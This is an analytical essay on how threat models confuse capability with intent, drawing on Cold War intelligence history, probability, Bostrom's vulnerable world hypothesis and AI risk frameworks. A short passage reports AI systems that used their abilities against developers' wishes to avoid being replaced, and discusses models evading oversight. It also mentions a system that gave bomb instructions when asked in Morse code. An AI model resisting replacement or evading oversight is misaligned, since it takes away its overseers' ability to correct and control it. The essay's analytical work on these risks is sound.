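# Treating capability as intent in AI threat models, and what unused capabilities show

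## Capability, intent and the step from one to the other

A threat model describes who might cause which harm, how, and how likely it is. Military planners write threat models about rival armies, security teams write them about hackers, and AI companies and safety researchers now write them about AI systems. Nearly all of them mix claims about what an actor can do with claims about what that actor wants or tends to do. The claims about ability are usually easier to check, because a satellite can photograph a missile silo and a researcher can test an AI model, but nobody can observe intentions directly. So analysts often show that an actor could cause great harm and then plan as if it will. Others make the opposite mistake and plan as if a harm that has not happened never will.

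Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) provides a good example in its November 2026 exam results for Beam, a language model that anyone can download and run. One exam was the Virology Capabilities Test, which has questions by virology experts on laboratory methods and troubleshooting. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only for picking exactly the right ones. Beam scored 52% on the 107 questions that need no images. On the same questions, human experts scored 21.1% and GLM-5.2, the best of the 13 models compared, scored 56.4%.

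Suppose a reader sees these numbers and concludes that a biological attack is coming. To get from the score to the attack, the reader needs at least five more premises:

1. Somebody wants to kill a great many people.
2. That person prefers a virus to other means, such as guns or explosives.
3. They can get what they need, which includes the model but also a laboratory, materials and time without interference.
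4. They keep going when the work fails.
5. They succeed.

The exam result bears on only part of the last premise. Beam is free to download, so access to the model is no obstacle, though access to a laboratory still is. Reflection AI warns that the test does not directly assess the model's willingness to give harmful help, success in a laboratory, or how much the model improves a user's work. None of this shows that an attack is unlikely, because a premise that nobody has argued for yet could well be true.

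### What the words mean

Capability is what an actor or AI system would succeed in doing if it tried, with the means it has. The words "if it tried" matter a lot. Almost everyone who owns a kitchen knife is capable of stabbing a neighbour, and almost nobody does it. The knife is then an unused capability, meaning a means of harm that an actor demonstrably had and did not use in the period studied. (The period needs stating, because a person who did nothing last year may act next year.)

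Intent is a person's or organisation's aim to cause a particular harm. A group that wants to bring down a government, for example, may not want to start an epidemic that would kill its own supporters. Opportunity is the access and circumstances that let a capable actor act, such as an unpatched software flaw or an unguarded target. An actor can have both capability and intent but lack opportunity.

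Propensity, meaning how often a system does something it is able to do in given circumstances, is the useful term for AI systems because researchers can measure it without first settling whether the system wants anything. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, treats measuring propensity as separate from testing for dangerous abilities. It argues that judging how likely an ability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it.

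Reflection AI gave Beam 249 requests connected with catastrophic biological harm, and it refused 62.9% of the time. This figure measures how often the model refused, not whether its answers would work, since the graders counted any substantive answer as a failure to refuse, even a wrong one. Propensity also depends on the circumstances. Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users put the request in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after its release. The system already had the knowledge, but it was much more likely to share it when asked in Morse code than in plain English.

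Uplift is how much an AI system raises a person's chance of success compared with using other available tools. Even a highly capable model gives little uplift to a trained virologist who would have succeeded anyway, or to a novice who would fail even with its help.

### Three things that people call capability

Arguments about capability often go wrong because the word covers possession of means, such as a state's missile in a silo, demonstrated skill, such as that of a laboratory team that has grown a virus before, and test scores, such as a model's 52% on a virology exam. Any of these can exist without the others. An army can own aircraft that its pilots cannot fly well, and a skilled virologist may have no laboratory.

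On Reflection AI's virology exam, human experts answered only about a fifth of the questions correctly, yet experts of this kind do grow viruses in laboratories. Beam answered about half correctly, but the exam provides no evidence that it could guide anyone through a single experiment. The exam therefore does not rank people and models by what they could accomplish in a laboratory. The ranking of models also changes from one task to another. Beam tied for third of 13 on the virology questions but came eleventh on a task in which models used software tools to design DNA fragments. It passed 23 of 28 completed attempts at that task, where a pass meant only that the design satisfied automatic checks on a computer.

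Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, describe a related confusion between a criterion, the quality an evaluator cares about, and a metric, the number that stands in for it. People who treat the number as the quality can no longer ask whether it was a good stand-in. Carro and colleagues also separate studies of real-world impact from capability tests, because impact studies usually involve human subjects and measure what changes when those people get the AI's help.

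Test scores can also be falsely reassuring. Song and colleagues point out that developers and users often discover unexpected abilities after release, and that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A low score may mean that the model cannot do the task, or that the testers did not find the right way to ask.

### Singer's formula

Defence analysts have a standard shorthand for how ability and aim combine: threat equals capability times intent. Greenhough, in *The origin of threat assessment*, traces it to a 1958 paper by the political scientist J. David Singer, who wrote it like this:

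threat-perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Singer was writing about disarmament and proposed that states hand their weapons to the United Nations for safekeeping. Both terms on the right of the formula are estimates, so it describes how threatening a rival looks to someone with limited information. Greenhough calls it a "quasi-formula", which seems fair because neither term has units.

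Still, if threat is capability multiplied by intent, it is zero whenever either factor is zero, however large the other is. Britain's nuclear submarines could destroy American cities, but hardly anyone in Washington worries about them. Greenhough similarly argues that the perceived Soviet threat vanished at the end of the Cold War because the Soviet Union fell and the intent went with it, not because the capability changed.

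More often, one factor is unknown. If both are scored from 0 to 1, and analysts estimate capability at 0.9 but can only place intent between 0.001 and 0.5, the product lies between 0.0009 and 0.45. Better measurement of capability would not narrow that 500-fold range. A capability estimate does set a ceiling on the threat, because the product can never exceed either factor. Good evidence of *in*capability is therefore very valuable, since it shows that the threat is close to zero whatever anyone intends.

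In these terms, an analyst who infers "they will" from "they can" has implicitly set intent to 1, while one who treats past inaction as proof of safety has set it to 0.

The formula treats its factors as separate, but a government that wants a war will usually build an army for it, so capability is sometimes evidence of intent. How strong this evidence is depends on how often actors without the intent acquire the same capability. The formula also treats its factors as fixed. In *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities*, a history of the CIA's Cold War forecasts, Garthoff observes that American estimators almost never considered that Soviet aims and forces might be partly a reaction to American ones.

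The formula also has no term for how bad the harm would be. A small chance of an enormous disaster can deserve a lot of preparation. According to Garthoff, this was roughly why Cold War analysts leaned towards the worst plausible case. They thought an underestimate could bring defeat, while an overestimate would only mean buying too much insurance. That is a decent argument for preparing, but it is easily mistaken for evidence that an attack is likely.

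### Team B and the Soviet arsenal

Intelligence agencies have faced this problem for much longer than AI researchers. In 1976 the CIA's director, George Bush, let a panel of outside experts re-examine the data behind the American agencies' joint forecasts of Soviet nuclear forces, which were part of a series called the National Intelligence Estimates. The historian Richard Pipes led the panel, which became known as Team B. The organisers deliberately picked people who took a darker view of Soviet aims than the agencies did.

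In *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), the Team B panel complained mainly that the official analysts studied weapons and neglected purposes. The panel argued that the analysts had no theory of what Soviet leaders wanted, so they fell back on "mirror-imaging", or assuming that an adversary thinks as you do. Americans saw nuclear war as mutual suicide and built weapons to deter it, so the analysts supposed that the Soviets did the same. Team B based its own picture of Soviet aims on more than missile counts, drawing largely on military doctrine, Russian history and the leaders' statements to their own people.

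But the panel also inferred aims from hardware. It wrote that the reinforcing of Soviet command posts against nuclear blast "clearly demonstrates Soviet intent to achieve a true war fighting capability". It treated civil defence shelters the same way, although a government that only feared an attack would also have reason to build them. Team B admitted that the scarcity of tanker aircraft, the Backfire bomber's short flights and the choice of bases all fitted a plane for use against Europe and China, but argued that the Soviets could refuel it to reach America. It also expected perhaps 500 Backfires by early 1984, and thought that these and the Fencer, another new Soviet attack aircraft, would together exceed what the nearer targets required.

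Team B knew that the Soviets were spending heavily on new ways to detect American submarines, and it found the absence of any working system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one. Evidence could hardly have counted against the threat under this reasoning, because finding a system and failing to find one would both have supported the belief in a threat.

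Garthoff concludes that virtually all of the panel's criticisms proved wrong. The Soviets had 235 Backfires in 1984, fewer than half the number forecast, and when Team B described a relentless build-up, they had recently slowed the growth of their military spending. But the official estimators had also made mistakes. The CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives* (1977), a draft internal review, called the panel's alternative view "asserted, not documented" but agreed that the agencies had put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives. It also upheld the charge of mirror-imaging. In the late 1960s, for example, the agencies had wrongly expected the Soviets to be content with rough equality in missiles.

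The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) still defends the panel, crediting it with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat and claiming that some of the same errors persist in American assessments of adversaries. Garthoff thinks the panel had little direct effect on the estimates. In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, the Senate Intelligence Committee declined to judge who was right about the Soviet Union but faulted the exercise for drawing the panel from one segment of opinion. It seems most reasonable to conclude that Team B was right to ask about intent but answered with far more confidence than its evidence allowed.

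### October 1973

Three years earlier, Israeli and American analysts had made the opposite mistake. By early October 1973, the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had placed forces along the Suez Canal, opposite Israeli-occupied Sinai, and Syria had moved several divisions up to the Golan Heights. According to a New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) report on declassified documents, a source in Syria had also given the CIA what he said was a detailed war plan. The analysts still thought war was implausible, and the Egyptian and Syrian attack on 6 October surprised both Israeli and American intelligence.

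Cohen and Davis (2012) explain in *Excessive Reliance on Deterrence Theory* that the analysts dismissed what they could see because an Arab attack looked illogical given Israel's overwhelming military superiority, and both governments therefore assumed that deterrence would hold. The analysts of 1973 thus inferred intent from capability when they expected Arab weakness to bring restraint, as Team B did when it expected greater Soviet strength to bring greater aggression.

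The analysts were partly mistaken about what Egypt's military capability was for. Egypt could gain something from a war without being able to defeat Israel. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) faults the agency's analysts for not exploring whether leaders might fight for political ends even at the risk of losing. But in an essay in the same collection, the agency historian Matthew Penney writes that they did consider whether Sadat might start a war he knew he would lose, and then judged that there would be no attack. If Penney is right, the failure lay in how they weighed that possibility.

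This case should be read with some caution, because everyone who studies it knows how it ended. Penney (2012), in *Intelligence and the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*, quotes an official review from December 1973 that called the intelligence "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate" but not conclusive. Avi Shlaim's *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* criticizes Israel's own inquiry for dwelling on the signs that had pointed to an attack and paying too little attention to the many that had pointed the other way.

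### Base rates and reference classes

Instead of guessing at intent from scratch, analysts can look at what happened in similar cases. A base rate is how often an event happens in a defined group of cases, called the reference class, over a defined time. For instance, an analyst in 1973 could have asked how often states that mass troops on a border attack within a month.

Every case belongs to many groups. Egypt was a state with troops massed on a border, but it was also a weaker state facing a much stronger one, and those two groups could easily have very different rates of attack. Choosing a narrower group makes the examples more similar to the case at hand but leaves fewer of them.

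Much of Team B's argument can be read as a dispute about reference classes. The panel conceded that the Soviets had been cautious and had preferred to back down whenever a military confrontation with the United States loomed, which at face value is a low base rate of aggression. But Team B attributed the caution to military inferiority, and concluded that the record would be no guide to how the Soviet Union would behave if it pulled ahead. The argument is coherent, and hindsight only partly undermines it. By Garthoff's figures, the United States still had 9,200 strategic warheads to the Soviets' 6,000 in 1980, and the Soviet Union was still behind on the verge of its collapse. Team B's forecast of Soviet superiority was wrong, but because that superiority never arrived, the claim that it would lead to aggression was not fully tested.

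The same problem comes up with AI. In another of Reflection AI's exams, on laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens, all 13 models beat the expert benchmark of 31%. One could use models that outscore experts as the reference class and count how many led to an attack, but several of these models are very new, and a few months without an attack would be weak evidence about the next ten years. One could instead use the share of people who would ever attempt a biological attack. That share is surely tiny among all users, but it may be large among members of a group that has already tried to obtain a pathogen. Both shares are legitimate base rates, so a threat model has to specify which of these populations it covers.

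### People and AI systems as the actor

The step from capability to intent appears in two kinds of AI threat model. In a misuse model, as in the virology example, the dangerous actor is a human and the AI system is a tool. Such a model needs estimates of both the human's intent and the AI system's propensity to help, since refusals make the system less useful to that person.

In a misalignment model, the AI system is the actor, and the harm comes from its pursuing something its developers did not want. The typical worry is loss of control, in which advanced systems come to operate outside human control and people have no clear way to regain it. Song and colleagues want researchers to test for abilities that could undermine control, such as evading oversight or carrying out cyberattacks. They want separate study of how often and why systems use those abilities against their developers' wishes,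 because a system able to evade its overseers will not necessarily do so. They also cite evidence that some systems have used such abilities against their developers' wishes in certain scenarios, for example to avoid being replaced. This evidence shows that the propensity is not zero, but neither it nor good behaviour in a handful of tests establishes how high the propensity is in ordinary use.

Many developers nonetheless base their safety rules on capability thresholds, which are levels of measured ability at which a company's framework requires stronger safeguards. One practical reason is that a company can test before release what its model can do, but has no comparable test for the intentions of everyone who might use it.

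## When capability is good evidence of use, and when it is not

A company that bases its safety rules on capability thresholds assumes that capability helps predict harm. Whether that assumption is sound depends on what else has to happen before anyone gets hurt, and on whether people with a dangerous capability are more likely than others to want to misuse it. Both conditions can be stated precisely using basic probability.

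### Harm as a chain of conditions

Take one actor, one kind of deliberate harm and one year. Let I mean that the actor intends the harm, C that they are capable of it, O that they have the opportunity, A that they make an attempt and H that the harm happens. If the vertical bar means "given", then:

P(H) = P(I) × P(C | I) × P(O | I, C) × P(A | I, C, O) × P(H | I, C, O, A)

Capability already means that the actor would succeed if it tried, so the last term covers what other people do to stop the actor, such as a police raid. The attempt has its own term because people with the aim, the means and the chance can still lose their nerve or change their minds.

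As an invented example, suppose 1 actor in 1,000 intends the harm, and 5% of those are capable of it. Half of the capable ones have an opportunity, 40% of those with an opportunity go ahead, and half of the attempts get past the defenders. Multiplying these gives each actor a 1 in 200,000 chance of causing the harm in a given year.

Suppose a new tool raises capability among ill-intentioned actors from 5% to 50%. If nothing else changes, the risk rises tenfold, to 1 in 20,000. An analyst can calculate the tenfold increase without knowing the other terms, which is probably the best reason to measure capability so carefully. But the size of the risk still depends on those terms. An analyst who left out intent, in effect setting it to 1, would report a risk of 1 in 20.

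The conditions after each bar also affect the result. Perhaps only 1 person in 10,000 could carry out a certain attack, but among people who want to, it might be 1 in 20, because they study and practise. Multiplying the share of people with intent by the share of *all* people with the capability would then understate the risk 500-fold. An analyst can also make almost anything look unlikely by splitting it into 15 steps and guessing a modest probability for each, especially if the attacker has several routes and the analyst counts only one.

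### When having the means is a sign of intent

The chain runs from intent to capability. Analysts usually have to reason the other way, because they see the capability and want to know about the intent. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, covers this:

P(I | C) = P(C | I) × P(I) / [P(C | I) × P(I) + P(C | not I) × P(not I)]

Finding a capability raises the probability that an actor intends harm only if actors who intend harm have that capability more often than actors who don't. If both groups have it equally often, finding it leaves that probability unchanged.

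In a hypothetical population of a million actors, 1,000 intend a certain harm, and either of two capabilities would allow it. The first is expensive and has no other use, so 60% of those who intend the harm acquire it, but only 1 in 1,000 of the others do. The second is a by-product of general skill, and 60% of those who intend the harm have it, as do 50% of the others.

| | Costly, single-purpose capability | By-product of general skill |
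|---|---|---|
| Capable actors who intend harm | 600 | 600 |
| Capable actors who do not | 999 | 499,500 |
| Share of capable actors who intend harm | 37.5% | 0.12% |

Before seeing any capability, an analyst would put the chance that a given actor intends harm at 0.1%. Seeing the single-purpose capability would raise that estimate to 37.5%, while seeing the general one would barely change it. The civil defence shelters that worried Team B were closer to the general kind. An actor who wants to hide its aims can therefore choose means that also have an innocent use.

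Most of what AI models can do belongs in the right-hand column. Beam is a general-purpose model, so a person who downloads it has acquired some virology knowledge along with help on tax forms, and the download is almost no evidence about that person. The same goes for the model's own propensities. A system that learns to find software flaws because its developers trained it to program well has not thereby shown any tendency to attack anyone. (Some theorists argue that nearly any goal would give an advanced system reasons to seek power, an idea called instrumental convergence, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.)

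However, both columns contain the same 600 dangerous actors. They can still do the damage even when the capability is too general to help identify them.

Sometimes a capability creates the intent to use it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom describes a "safe first strike" scenario, in which a nuclear power could destroy its rival's weapons before the rival could use them. Two governments that only wanted to be left alone might then each be tempted to attack, for fear that the other would attack first. In that situation, capability is good evidence of future use even if nobody built the weapons with a war in mind.

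### Intentions that are hidden and can change

Some scholars of international relations think that governments should plan around other states' capabilities because they can never be sure of those states' intentions. The political scientist John Mearsheimer makes the best-known version of this argument. He argues that states have no world government to protect them, that all of them have some ability to attack, and that none can be certain what the others want now, let alone what they will want in 20 years. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, in the magazine India's World, summarises a 2026 article in which Mearsheimer concludes that states in this position "have no choice but to compete".

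Rosato (2015) supports the premise about uncertainty, arguing in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* that neither a great power's domestic character nor its behaviour is a reliable guide to its intentions. Even in a democracy, only a handful of people know the plans for using force, and they can lie about them. Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2016) discussed the question with Rosato in *Can Great Powers Discern Intentions?*

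Even if Rosato is right that nobody can reach confident conclusions about intentions, some intentions can still be more likely than others, and a probability can be small even when it is uncertain. American planners cannot prove that Britain will stay friendly, but they would be foolish to fear British and Russian submarines equally.

The point about change is more persuasive, because defences take time to build. Suppose a friendly neighbour has a 2% chance each year of turning hostile. The chance that it turns while an adequate defence is being built is 2% if construction takes one year, and about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰) if it takes ten. A country that waits for signs of hostility before starting a ten-year defence could be helpless for most of a decade. This is a good reason to start early on slow defences, even without evidence that the neighbour means harm. It is a much weaker reason to spend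 early on defences that a government could put up in a week.

The case for planning around capability rather than intent applies fairly well to AI. A system's propensities can change much faster than a country's foreign policy, since a new instruction or some further training may be enough to change them, and a developer cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Safeguards needed before release therefore have to rest largely on what the model can do.

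But preparation uses resources, and a government that arms against every capable neighbour may provoke the hostility it was guarding against.

### Many actors with a tiny chance each

A small probability of misuse per actor offers little comfort when there are enough actors. If each of n actors independently has a probability p of causing the harm in a year, the chance that a given one does not is 1 − p, and the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one event is therefore:

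1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of capable actors | If p is 1 in a million | If p is 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 99.995% | 9.5% |
| 100 million | almost 100% | 63% |

Bostrom bases much of his case on this effect. He imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never want to destroy a city, but some would, out of hatred, delusion, greed or even curiosity. Bostrom thinks hundreds of cities would probably be destroyed. He uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for the people who would act in ways that destroy civilisation, even if doing so greatly harmed them.

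Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises the story. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Devastation here means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity or a halving of world output for more than a decade. Bostrom considers this an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false.

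For Bostrom, whether a dangerous capability makes the world vulnerable depends on how much harm each use could do and how many actors would choose to use it. If it took five semi-skilled people a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same effort produced a germ that could kill billions, a single success would be enough for catastrophe. Bostrom also grants that a handful of actors able to launch a nuclear first strike would not be very alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to do so.

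The formula is correct, so any doubts must be about its inputs. For 10 million actors, moving one column to the right in the table reduces the probability from near-certainty to about 1 in 10, and nobody has measured p to within a factor of 100 for mass murder by unusual means. Evidence about lesser crimes is a poor substitute, since Bostrom himself says far fewer people would be willing to use a nuclear weapon than to hack a computer maliciously. p may also depend on who has the capability. If an ability spreads from a few thousand professionals to millions of amateurs, the newcomers may be more reckless but also more likely to fail. Numerical models of bioterrorism have all the same uncertainties.

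The assumption that attempts are independent is also questionable. Suppose a million people all rely on the same published method, and there is an even chance that the method doesn't work. Then the chance of at least one success cannot exceed 50%, however many people try. But copying makes further attacks more likely, because one successful attack shows everyone else that it can be done.

The economist Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance. That warning seems important because Bostrom thinks full protection would require, among other things, real-time surveillance of nearly everyone. Still, the many-actors argument is a reason to worry about widely available capabilities even when almost everyone who has them is harmless. Kitchen knives fit the argument, since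 some owners stab people every year, but societies tolerate that risk because one knife can do only limited damage.

### High stakes and neglected probabilities

The size of the harm also matters. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that kills 10 million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths a year, which would justify a serious budget. Even the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who complains that people overreact to unlikely disasters, accepts this kind of calculation. In *Probability Neglect* (2002), he notes that a 1 in 500,000 risk may not be worth one person's attention. But when 200 million people face that risk, it would strike 400 of them on average, and he thinks it deserves a good deal of attention.

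Calculating expected deaths still requires a probability. If the analyst knows only that the yearly chance lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion, the expected deaths lie between 1,000 a year and one per century. The alternatives also tend to carry high stakes. Bostrom argues that a complete halt to technological development would prevent dangerous new inventions but do enough harm to count as an existential catastrophe itself. Analysts can't choose between options simply by avoiding the worst case when every option has a terrible one.

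Sunstein argues that people stop considering probability once an outcome is frightening enough. He describes an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay to avoid a possible loss. For a $20 penalty, the median answer was $1 when the chance was 1% and $18 when it was 99%. For a painful but harmless electric shock, the median rose only from $7 to $10, even though the shock was 99 times as likely.

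Sunstein also ran an experiment on 83 law students, about cancer from arsenic in drinking water. A tenfold rise in the risk increased the average payment by 173% when the question simply mentioned cancer, and by 81% when it described the disease in gruesome terms. This is in the same direction as the electric shock result, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant. Both experiments used imaginary payments, and neither studied professional threat analysts. It still seems plausible that a threat report that vividly describes an epidemic but gives no probability would affect its readers the way the electric shock affected participants.

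Neglecting probability can also make people complacent. In another study that Sunstein cites, researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, and 90% said they wouldn't wear a seatbelt. Over 40,000 trips, that adds up to about a 1% chance of death.

*Fear of Democracy* (Kahan, Slovic and colleagues, 2005) criticises Sunstein's wider account of public fear, including his proposal to delegate authority to counterbalance that fear. The dispute is mostly about who should decide, and it doesn't remove the difference between a 1% chance and a 99% chance.

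### Possibilistic thinking

The sociologist Lee Clarke openly defends worst-case reasoning in *An Interview with Lee Clarke*. He calls it "possibilistic thinking" and wants to use it to balance thinking about probabilities. Airline passengers know that a crash is very unlikely, but they also know what happens if something goes badly wrong at thirty thousand feet, and he thinks it is reasonable to worry about both the odds and the consequences. He also points to Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005. Engineers knew how to prevent the flooding and social scientists knew how many residents would stay behind, but officials acted as if nobody could have prepared.

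In *Possibilistic Thinking* (2008), Clarke argues that large disasters are too rare to provide a meaningful distribution of past events, so a method that relies on such distributions will handle them badly. He says his approach emphasises consequences without ignoring likelihood.

This modest form of worst-case thinking is hard to object to, because listing the ways a system could fail is useful before anyone can attach numbers to them. Sunstein similarly concedes that people who cannot assign probabilities at all might do well to focus on the worst case. But Clarke's examples depend on probabilities more than he acknowledges. He compares worst-case thinking to buying life insurance, yet insurers set their prices from death rates, and a buyer who ignored those rates could easily overpay. Another of his examples, Hurricane Katrina, was in his words "predictable and predicted".

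In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment*, the sociologist Furedi argues that people who keep asking what could possibly go wrong come to treat the answers as what is likely to happen. His main example is the American case for invading Iraq in 2003. When a reporter asked for evidence that Iraq was supplying terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, replied that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. President Bush said that America could not wait for final proof, which might come as a mushroom cloud. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of such weapons.

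Rumsfeld's maxim that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is wrong as a general rule. By Bayes' rule, a search that would probably have found weapons, and did not, lowers the probability that they exist. A better search lowers it more. Team B also broke Bayes' rule when it reasoned about Soviet submarine detection.

Furedi is less fair to the other side. Acting before there is proof can be sensible when the action is small and reversible, but an invasion is neither. Clarke's defence of preparing for floods therefore gives little support to preventive war, although both respond to a frightening possibility.

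### Claims that no observation could refute

A similar problem arises in computer security. Herley (2016) points out in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that a break-in proves a system was insecure, but no observation can prove a system secure, since a break-in might still come later. A prediction of an attack can therefore come true, but without a deadline it can never be proven false. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, says he used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident. This doesn't refute the experts who would call the password insecure, because they never said when the attack would come.

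Some people try to avoid predicting what attackers will do by discussing only what they can do. Herley quotes a textbook that merges the two, saying that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The usual justification is that many computer attacks cost almost nothing to carry out. If that is true, ability would be better evidence of use for cheap automated attacks than for a year of laboratory work, but somebody has to check what attacks cost and how attackers behave.

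As a result, precautions accumulate, because a newly discovered attack can justify adding one, but even a long period without attacks can't justify dropping one. Nobody can rank them, either. Herley gives the example of a user who follows the advice to have a different strong password for each of 100 accounts, and says remembering them all would be like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi.

An unfalsifiable claim may still be true, and Herley doesn't say that the precautions are worthless. Passengers have the same experience with or without lifeboats until their ship sinks. And if an attack hits only one user in a million each year, researchers would probably have to follow millions of users for several years to see whether a precaution helps.

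His remedy is to state the conditions under which a claim would be wrong. "This model's abilities will lead to a catastrophe" states no such conditions. "A group with no trained biologists will use a model of this kind in a biological attack by 2030" would be wrong if 2030 passed without such an attack. Furedi recounts that in late 2008 a panel of experts told Congress that a biological terrorist attack was likely by 2013, and that former senator Bob Graham spoke of 10 or 100 times as many deaths as on September 11. No attack on that scale happened. One miss doesn't prove a forecaster wrong if they only said "likely", but a series of dated forecasts can show whether they tend to exaggerate.

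### Designing a defence and forecasting an attack

A security engineer should still plan for hostile users. A lock designer has to consider what happens if a skilled burglar attacks the lock, and can do so without knowing how many burglars live nearby. In terms of the chain, the designer sets intent and attempt to 1 and works on the remaining terms. Assuming a clever adversary is sound here because an attacker, unlike rain falling on a roof, looks for the weakest point.

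Cryptographers prove that a method is secure, whatever the attacker's motive, if the attacker cannot solve a certain mathematical problem. Herley notes that such a proof shows that the method is sufficient for security under its assumptions, and that a successful attack would reveal an error. The proof doesn't show that the method is necessary.

A forecaster, by contrast, is trying to estimate how likely an attempt is, so setting that probability to 1 assumes the answer. If a safety team finds that determined testers can get past a model's refusals nine times out of ten, that result is useful to whoever has to repair the refusals, but it would be a serious mistake to report it as a 90% chance of an attack.

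No one can afford to defend against everything, so someone has to choose between a better lock and a smoke alarm, or between biosecurity and ordinary hospital care. Those choices require estimates of how often each harm will happen and how much each defence would reduce it. An organisation can reasonably design each defence against a determined adversary and still use ordinary probabilities to decide which defences to buy.

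### What a record of non-use can show

If capability alone is weak evidence that an attack will come, a long period without one is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Suppose a harm has a constant yearly probability p, independent from year to year. The chance of no events in n years is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians often take as their upper limit the value of p that would make so quiet a record only 5% likely:

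(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, a record of 75 years without an event gives an upper limit of about 3/75, or 4% a year. That is the highest rate that fits the record reasonably well, and the true rate could be far lower. But a 4% yearly rate would mean an 87% chance of at least one event in the next 50 years, so the record doesn't rule out a serious risk. It is strong evidence against a rate of 10% a year, at which the chance of 75 years without an event would be about 1 in 2,700.

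A short record rules out very little. After one year with no recorded use, the exact upper limit on the yearly probability of use is 95%, and after three such years it is 63%. Many of the AI models that worry people most are only about one to three years old.

Counting actors instead of years seems to help in estimating the risk from each person, but it helps little in estimating the total number of attacks. If a million people have a capability for a year and none misuses it, the upper limit on each person's chance of misusing it in a year is about 3 in a million. Among the same million people, that rate would still mean about three attacks next year.

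The calculation also assumes that observers would have noticed any event. Nobody could hide a nuclear explosion over a city, but victims of a computer intrusion may never discover it, or may keep quiet about it. If only a third of events become known, the upper limit for 75 years triples to 12%.

The absence of successful attacks also doesn't show that nobody tried. If police stop 90% of attacks of some kind, ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time. Counting attempts lets an analyst distinguish this case from one where nobody tried, which matters because here safety depends entirely on the police. The millennium bug is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Furedi treats the fear of mass computer failure in 2000 as a panic, but programmers had spent years repairing the faulty code, so the absence of mass failure doesn't by itself show how dangerous the bug would have been without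 those repairs.

A constant yearly rate is also a big assumption. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and 81 years without use gives an upper limit of 3.7% on the yearly rate. But deterrence may explain much of that record, and deterrence can lapse. Bostrom writes that American war plans leaned further towards striking first before the mid-1960s, when both superpowers acquired forces that could survive an attack and hit back. He also cites research suggesting that better sensors, drones and AI could undermine those forces' ability to survive, in which case the past years of restraint would be weak evidence about future use.

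Near misses can supplement the count of years. Bostrom cites one estimate, based on such incidents, that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. He also cites Kennedy's belief that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to nuclear war. But he notes that prominent scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the probability was always very low. The 81-year record is consistent with either a high risk and good luck or a low risk.

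Survivorship also affects the record for the very worst harms, because people can study that record only if they lived through it. If 1,000 civilisations each had a 2% yearly chance of destroying themselves, about 220 would remain after 75 years, and historians in every one of them could truthfully report that their civilisation had never destroyed itself. Philosophers dispute how far survivors should discount their own good record. The problem hardly arises for a poisoning or a cyberattack, because plenty of people survive to record it.

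## How AI risk frameworks treat intent

AI companies have to plan for harms that have never happened, so they have no good record for estimating how often those harms would occur. But they can test their models. Their published safety frameworks therefore rely heavily on capability thresholds, which describe what a model could help someone do in much more detail than who would want to do it.

### What the thresholds measure

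OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI systems' ability to improve AI. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI lists each capability next to the harm it associates with it, as in these four cases:

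| Threshold | What the model can do | Harm that OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Give people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | More likely and more frequent terrorist attacks |
| Critical, biology and chemistry | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without human intervention | Possibly millions of deaths |
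| High, cybersecurity | Automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of software flaws | A larger volume of existing kinds of attack |
| Critical, cybersecurity | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or run new kinds of attack, with little or no human direction | Catastrophe caused by a single actor |

The middle column usually leads to the right-hand one only if somebody wants the harm. In the first row, for example, terrorist attacks become more frequent only if some people already want to carry them out and lack of know-how is holding them back. OpenAI assumes that such people exist but doesn't estimate how many.

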